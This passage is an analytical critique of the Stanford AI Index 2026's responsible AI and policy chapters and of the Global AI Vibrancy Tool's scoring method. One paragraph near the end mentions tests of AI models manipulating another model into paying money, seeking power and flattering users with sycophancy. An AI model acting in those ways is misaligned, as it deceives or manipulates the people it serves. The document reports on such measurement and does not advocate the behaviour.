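| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who prepared the reports | the researchers | the companies | 7 by companies, 6 by the researchers |
| Criteria | 100 | the same 100 | 100, only 9 of them unchanged |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from a new procedure in which companies wrote their own reports for the first time and could include information they had never published. In 2025, the researchers added 55 new criteria and made some of the old ones stricter. They also prepared reports for six companies that did not submit one. These companies scored about half as high as the others, partly because outsiders cannot find unpublished information.

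Four of the 13 companies in 2025 were newcomers with low scores: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. Without them, the average would have been 49. Wan and colleagues give the exact change since 2024 for eight of the nine companies they scored in both years. Those eight lost about 6 points on average, a third of the 18-point fall in the overall average.

Some of the decline is real. Seven of the nine companies scored lower than in 2024, and some stopped disclosing certain information. OpenAI no longer names the provider of its computing power, AI21 Labs no longer gives the size of its training data, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. But the changes differed widely between companies, with Meta falling from 60 to 31 and IBM rising from 64 to 95. It is reasonable to conclude that several major companies became more secretive in 2025, but the average scores of 37, 58 and 40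 don't show by how much. Wan and colleagues list the changes in criteria, companies and reporting as possible causes of the fall, but the AI Index chapter mentions none of them.

### The survey of organisations

The survey with McKinsey covers business leaders in several regions and industries, but none in China. It rates how far organisations have put responsible AI into practice, from 1 (basic practices developed) to 4 (comprehensive practices fully in operation). The average rose from 2.0 in 2024 to 2.3 in 2025. The share of organisations without any responsible AI policy fell from 24 to 11 percent. The obstacles respondents named most often were gaps in knowledge and training (59 percent), limited budgets (48 percent) and unclear regulation (41 percent).

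These answers are self-reported, and a company that has a policy may not follow it. Among organisations that had incidents, the share that rated their own response as "excellent" fell from 28 to 18 percent. This could mean that their responses got worse or that they now judge themselves more strictly.

In the survey, the share of organisations that give AI-specific governance roles the main responsibility for AI governance rose from 14 to 17 percent. One of the report's highlights misreports this by stating that such roles "grew 17%" in 2025, but the survey did not count the roles.

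### Research papers

Stanford HAI measures academic interest by counting papers on responsible AI at six leading conferences. The team searches for keywords, has people check papers that match the most ambiguous ones, such as "bias", and uses a language model to check the rest. The count rose 19 percent, from 1,278 in 2024 to 1,521 in 2025. The largest group is security and safety, with 641 papers. Its keywords include "fraud detection" and "forensic analysis", so not all of this work is about making AI itself safer.

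The figures by country are harder to believe. According to the 2026 edition, the number of these papers from the United States fell by exactly half, from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while the number from China rose from 322 to 812. The worldwide total grew by 19 percent. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), the web page for the previous edition's chapter, gives the same worldwide total of 1,278 for 2024, so the team has not revised that number.

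Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publications overall. That lead makes it plausible that China is ahead in this field too, but it does not explain such a change in a single year. The appendix describes how the team finds the papers but not how it assigns them to countries. A change in how it assigns them, or an error, seems more likely than a real collapse in American research. Until Stanford HAI explains the figures, they are not good evidence that China has overtaken the United States in responsible AI.

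### What the chapter cannot track

Stanford HAI writes that the standardised data needed to track progress over time "does not exist" for dimensions such as fairness, privacy and explainability. For privacy and fairness, the chapter mostly scores countries on their laws and institutions, which gives some evidence about governments but very little about how AI models treat people. The scores come from a survey that researchers completed by February 2024.

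The chapter has data on one kind of unfairness, the gap in performance between languages. On a Slovenian reasoning test, Mistral Medium 3.1 scored 90 percent in the standard language and 53.2 percent in the Cerkno dialect. Each question has two possible answers, so the dialect score is barely better than guessing.

Stanford HAI reports that there is no shared way to measure trade-offs between dimensions of responsible AI. In one study, a technique that protects privacy by adding noise during training reduced the accuracy of image classifiers by up to 33 percentage points. In the same study, training on more varied images improved robustness, explainability and accuracy, with only minor losses in privacy and fairness. Stanford HAI therefore goes too far when it writes in the report's highlights that improving one dimension "consistently degraded others". It acknowledges that the studies cover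 specific tasks, not general-purpose AI systems.

This list of gaps omits deception by AI models and loss of human control over them, and the chapter measures neither. Its closest measure is a new question in the McKinsey survey about "autonomous/unintended system actions". Forty-four percent of organisations considered this a relevant risk, and 29 percent were actively working to reduce it, but the survey question did not measure how often such actions happen. The table of responsible AI benchmarks lists MakeMePay, in which one model tries to persuade another to give it money, but the chapter reports no scores from it. Tests of related tendencies have existed for some time. Ren and colleagues' 2024 study found that more capable models did worse on two of them, one measuring power-seeking in text-based games and the other measuring sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to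 hear.

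## How the report tracks government action, ranks countries and is used by governments

The policy chapter of the 2026 edition counts government actions on AI, including laws, regulations and contracts. These counts are good evidence of how active governments are on AI, but not of how strictly they control it, because a minor law usually counts as much as a major one.

| What the chapter counts | How the team finds it | Latest figure |
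|---|---|---|
| National laws in the G20 | AI agents search official websites, a language model sorts the results, staff check them | 96 laws from 2016 to 2025 |
| U.S. state laws | search for "artificial intelligence" in the final texts, plus an outside tracker | 150 in 2025 |
| U.S. federal regulations | search for "artificial intelligence" in the Federal Register, the government's official journal | 58 in 2025 |
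| Witnesses in Congress | staff select hearings that are mainly about AI | 102 in 2025 |
| U.S. public spending | search for AI terms in contracts and grants | $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024 |
| European public contracts | search for AI terms in contracts | $3.7 billion from 2013 to 2024 |

### Laws, regulations and hearings

To find national AI laws, Stanford HAI worked with Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks digital regulation. An AI agent searches legislative websites in the G20 countries using keywords in the local language and collects links. Google's Gemini model reads each document and discards those that are not AI laws. For the rest, it records details such as the law's number and status, and extracts the passages that justify including it. AI Index staff check every law on the final list, which catches laws included by mistake but not laws the agent missed.

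The United States has the most AI laws, with 25, followed by South Korea with 17, France and Japan with 10 each, and Italy with nine. China and India have one each. China's total is misleading because the count covers legislation and apparently leaves out rules issued by regulators. The chapter's timeline, for example, lists the mandatory labelling rules for AI-generated content that Chinese regulators issued in March 2025. The country chart also has no entry for the European Union, whose AI Act is much broader than most of the laws in the count.

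The U.S. laws include the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. South Korea's Framework Act sets the country's overall policy on AI. The report counts each as one law, and it counts a large bill with several AI provisions the same way. Stanford HAI warns that a single major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones.

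The totals are not comparable between editions either. The AI Index team's paper *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) counted 23 U.S. laws from 2017 to 2023. The 2026 edition lists 25 over a period ending two years later, but the team had changed its method by then, so the difference does not mean that Congress passed only two laws in those two years.

The count of state laws is cruder, because a law can qualify by mentioning artificial intelligence once. It also combines laws that restrict AI with laws that limit its regulation. The 2025 total gives equal weight to California's SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols, and Montana's Right to Compute Act, which limits the government's power to restrict private use of computing. The count also includes Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, although the state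 later postponed key compliance dates to mid-2026.

The count of federal regulations has the same problem, since a government can raise it by deregulating. The chapter's examples for 2025 include an export rule that the administration withdrew in May and President Trump's order "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which told agencies to suspend or rescind actions taken under the previous administration's AI order.

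The hearings data is more selective, since staff include only hearings with AI as the central subject. The number of witnesses rose from five in 2017 to 131 in 2023, then fell to 102 in 2025. In the current Congress, 37 percent of witnesses come from industry and 38 percent are in the "other" category, which includes civil society and nonprofit organisations, although Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group.

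The team has also counted how often politicians mention AI in parliamentary proceedings. According to Fattorini and colleagues, the United Kingdom had the most mentions in 2023, the year it hosted the first international AI safety summit. The 2026 edition has no such count, which is no great loss because the count shows only that politicians are talking about AI, not what they want to do about it.

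### National strategies

The data on national AI strategies comes mainly from the consultancy Oxford Insights. It records whether a government has published a strategy, and Stanford HAI cautions that publishing one shows intent, not progress. Countries with new strategies include Ethiopia, Nigeria, Nepal and Costa Rica. The chapter maps countries by year of adoption but gives no worldwide total in its text.

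Its first highlight is that strategies are spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago. This is close to true by definition, since a country that already has a strategy cannot adopt its first one. The finding that emerging economies adopted more than half of the new strategies in 2024 is more informative.

### Public spending

The team finds AI spending by searching contracts and grants for a long list of AI terms. It then uses language models to estimate whether each match is about AI, and staff review the doubtful ones. For US awards, the team counts only money committed after AI is first mentioned in the award. Earlier versions could count an award's whole history, which inflated past spending when agencies added AI work to older projects. All money committed after the first mention still appears to count, even if AI is a small part of the work.

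The U.S. total is more than five times the European one, but $15.9 billion of it is grants, which the European data leaves out. The United States spent $3.9 billion on contracts, close to Europe's $3.7 billion. Even this comparison is rough, because European records often give the maximum value of a long-term agreement instead of the amount spent. Stanford HAI presents the two sets of results separately for this reason.

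The chapter's highlights list private investment in 2025 as 14 times the total of 12 years of U.S. public spending. This comparison understates the annual gap, because private investment in 2025 was nearly 50 times public spending in 2024, the latest year available, when public spending was about $5.9 billion.

### AI sovereignty

The 2026 edition introduces a five-part framework for AI sovereignty, which it defines as a state's ability to decide independently how AI is developed, used and governed within its jurisdiction.

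| Part | What the chapter measures | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | AI supercomputers with public backing, 2025 | China 85, Europe and Central Asia 44, North America 41, South Asia 2 |
| Data | rules that keep data in a country or restrict its transfer abroad, 2024 | East Asia and Pacific 77, sub-Saharan Africa 71, North America 3 |
| Models | AI models released by the end of 2025 | United States 1,618, China 849, Latin America and Caribbean 2 |
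| Applications | the fields in which each country invests | a few countries invest in nearly all fields, most in only some |
| Talent | movement of leading AI researchers and inventors | India is starting to gain more than it loses |

The framework is useful because it separates things that a government might control to very different degrees. For example, a country could have strict data rules but no AI models of its own. The measures are weaker, partly because counting supercomputers ignores their size. Owning a supercomputer also does not make a country independent, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all leading AI chips. Nvidia and OpenAI are helping to build what many governments call national AI infrastructure, which could replace one form of dependence with another.

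Comparing regions can also mislead, because they contain different numbers of countries. Stanford HAI calls North America a "striking outlier" because it has only three data rules, but the region consists mainly of the United States and Canada, while sub-Saharan Africa has nearly 50 countries. If the data cover all of them, both regions have about 1.5 rules per country.

The model counts come from a larger Epoch AI list than the one for notable models. Stanford HAI acknowledges that reporting is patchy outside the leading countries and that the count omits all models from sub-Saharan Africa, including AfriBERTa and EthioLLM.

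### How the Global AI Vibrancy Tool works

The AI Index team also runs the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, a website that scores and ranks countries on their AI activity. Stanford HAI says the tool began in 2017, and relaunched it in 2024 with more data. Fattorini and colleagues define vibrancy as the level of activity, development and impact of AI in a country. The 2024 version scores 36 countries on 42 indicators, grouped into eight "pillars".

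To be included, countries generally needed data for at least 70 percent of the indicators, averaged over three years. The team made exceptions for six countries it considered strategically important, including Russia, Saudi Arabia and Mexico, but advises caution with their results.

The calculation has three steps. The first puts every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

indicator score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value) × 100

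The second takes a weighted average of the indicators in each pillar, and the third does the same with the pillars:

pillar score = sum of (indicator weight × indicator score) ÷ sum of indicator weights

vibrancy score = sum of (pillar weight × pillar score) ÷ sum of pillar weights

Weights run from 0 to 10. Four senior members of the team each proposed a set, and the median became the default.

| Pillar | Weight | Share of total | Examples of indicators |
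|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 10 | 28.6% | papers, patents, notable models |
| Economy | 8 | 22.9% | private investment, hiring |
| Infrastructure | 6 | 17.1% | supercomputers, internet speed |
| Policy and governance | 4 | 11.4% | national strategy, laws, mentions in parliament |
| Responsible AI | 2 | 5.7% | submissions to conferences |
| Education | 2 | 5.7% | degree programmes in English |
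| Public opinion | 2 | 5.7% | social media posts |
| Diversity | 1 | 2.9% | balance of men and women in AI talent |

These weights reflect data quality as well as importance. The four experts considered education and responsible AI relatively important, but gave them low weights because the data were limited. Three indicators have a weight of zero for the same reason, so the default ranking uses only 39 of the 42 indicators.

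On its *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* page, Stanford HAI encourages users to change the weights with sliders. A hypothetical example with two indicators, each the only one in its pillar, shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose that across all countries the number of patents ranges from 0 to 1,000 and private investment from $0 to $50 billion.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents | 900 | 400 |
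| Patent score | 90 | 40 |
| Private investment | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| Investment score | 20 | 60 |
| Vibrancy score, patents weighted 10 and investment 5 | (900 + 100) ÷ 15 = 66.7 | (400 + 300) ÷ 15 = 46.7 |
| Vibrancy score, patents weighted 5 and investment 10 | (450 + 200) ÷ 15 = 43.3 | (200 + 600) ÷ 15 = 53.3 |

Country A leads when patents matter more, and Country B leads when investment does. Neither country has changed.

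The first step of the calculation also has a large effect because the country with the highest value always scores 100, so one very large value lowers every other country's score. In 2023, private investment was $67.2 billion in the U.S. and $7.8 billion in China, the second highest, so China scored at most 11.5 on this indicator. If U.S. investment doubled while investment elsewhere stayed the same, every other country's score would fall by about half.

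When a country lacks data for an indicator, the team gives it the median of all countries for that year. This keeps the country in the ranking, but it raises the scores of countries that would have scored low and lowers the scores of those that would have scored high.

### The latest ranking

The current version dates from 24 November 2025. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data through 2024 and reduced the number of indicators. According to the Indian news site LatestLY, the United States leads with a score of 78.6, followed by China with 36.95 and India with 21.59. Stanford HAI promised another update by the end of 2026 but had not released it by 17 November.

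| | Data for 2023 | Data for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 70.06 (1st) | 78.6 (1st) |
| China | 40.17 (2nd) | 36.95 (2nd) |
| India | 25.54 (4th) | 21.59 (3rd) |
| United Kingdom | 27.21 (3rd) | below India |

India moved up a place although its score fell by about 4 points. The United Kingdom's score must have fallen by more than 5 points. British AI activity probably did not shrink that much in a year. The new set of indicators or a larger U.S. lead could explain the drop. AI Spectrum India reported that India had climbed from seventh place, not fourth. The team may have recalculated the earlier ranking with its new indicators, but this is a guess.

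The U.S. lead over China in the tool's scores grew from 30 points to 42, yet the 2026 edition reports that the performance gap between the two countries' best AI models has effectively closed. Both results can be right because the tool scores countries mostly on quantity, and none of the 42 indicators in its 2024 version measures how well a country's models perform.

### Totals and per-person scores

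The default ranking uses totals, which favour large countries. Users can also adjust it for population, which changes the order. For 2023, Luxembourg ranked first per person with a score of 46.84, followed by Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29. India is not among the nine countries that Fattorini and colleagues single out for their per-person scores.

Totals are better for judging which countries have the most influence on AI worldwide, and per-person figures for judging how much AI activity a country has for its size. However, a few companies or researchers can greatly change the per-person score of a country as small as Luxembourg.

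Despite its name, the default ranking includes some rates as well as totals. Luxembourg came third in the tool's separate index of economic competitiveness, less than a point behind China, largely because of its hiring rate, its concentration of AI talent and the number of AI workers moving there.

### What the ranking is called

Some writers treat this ranking as the AI Index itself. Mahajan (2025), in *AI-Family Integration Index (AFII)*, uses the positions of the "top 10 countries ranked in the Stanford AI Index (2024)" as a measure of AI power. NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China* (2025) describes the result as a ranking of competitiveness. The yearly report compares countries on many separate measures, while the overall ranking comes from the tool and depends on the weights its makers chose. A country's rank attributed to the "Stanford AI Index" may therefore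 come from either the report or the tool.

### Objections to the ranking

The team was once reluctant to rank countries. An undated early description of the tool, reproduced on Roger Swannell's website as *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, warned that single rankings are "notoriously tricky" and can be highly subjective. The tool offered readers adjustable settings instead. The later version keeps those settings but also has a default ranking, which is the one news outlets report.

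Economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati argues more broadly in *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) that AI readiness indexes often give a distorted view of countries' capabilities by rewarding formal strategies and patents. The Vibrancy Tool rewards both. Under its 2024 weights, having a national strategy is worth 4.4 points out of 100 if at least one other country lacks one, and leading the world in patents is worth 3.3.

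These are small parts of the total, and they make no difference to the U.S. lead. They matter more in the middle of the ranking, where only 9 points separated third place from tenth in 2023. Publishing a strategy added nearly half that many points, whether or not the government carried it out. Leading in mentions of AI in parliament added another 2.6 points, more than the United Kingdom's lead over India that year.

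Mahajan objects that such indexes neglect emotional and cultural readiness for AI in settings such as elderly care. The tool does not measure this and is not designed to. Mahajan's alternative, which gives Singapore 9.6 out of 10 and the United States 7.4, is at least as open to dispute because it uses equal weights and scores based partly on qualitative judgement.

Fattorini and colleagues had already acknowledged the ranking's main statistical weaknesses in their 2024 paper: it relies heavily on the weights, small changes can reorder countries below the top few, and one unusual year can shift a country's position. They planned to add three- or five-year averages. Letting users adjust the weights is a reasonable solution for careful users, but it does little for someone who reads only that India ranked third.

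### Use by governments

Stanford HAI describes the 2026 edition as "relied on by governments" and others. In the 2025 edition, it wrote that policymakers and government agencies around the world used the report. On the project's web page, it says that high-level policymakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have referred to the report.

None of these statements identifies an official document, the figure it cited or a decision that followed. Stanford HAI benefits from being seen as influential, so its own description is weak evidence that governments rely on the report. It is still plausible that officials cite it, since it is free, covers many countries and often appears in the news. The Associated Press, for example, cited it on China's emergence as a counterweight to the United States in AI.

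Governments can also cite a figure without relying on it. A minister might quote a ranking to defend a plan that the government has already approved. Better evidence of reliance would be a budget paper or impact assessment that used a figure from the report to choose between options, especially if earlier drafts showed that the figure changed the choice.

Whether a government can fairly cite the report depends on the claim it is making. An Indian official could fairly cite India's third-place ranking as a sign that the country has a lot of AI activity in total, but not as proof that most Indians benefit from AI or that India's best models are the third best in the world. Likewise, an American official could cite the 58 federal regulations as evidence that the government was paying attention to AI, but not that the rules had become stricter.
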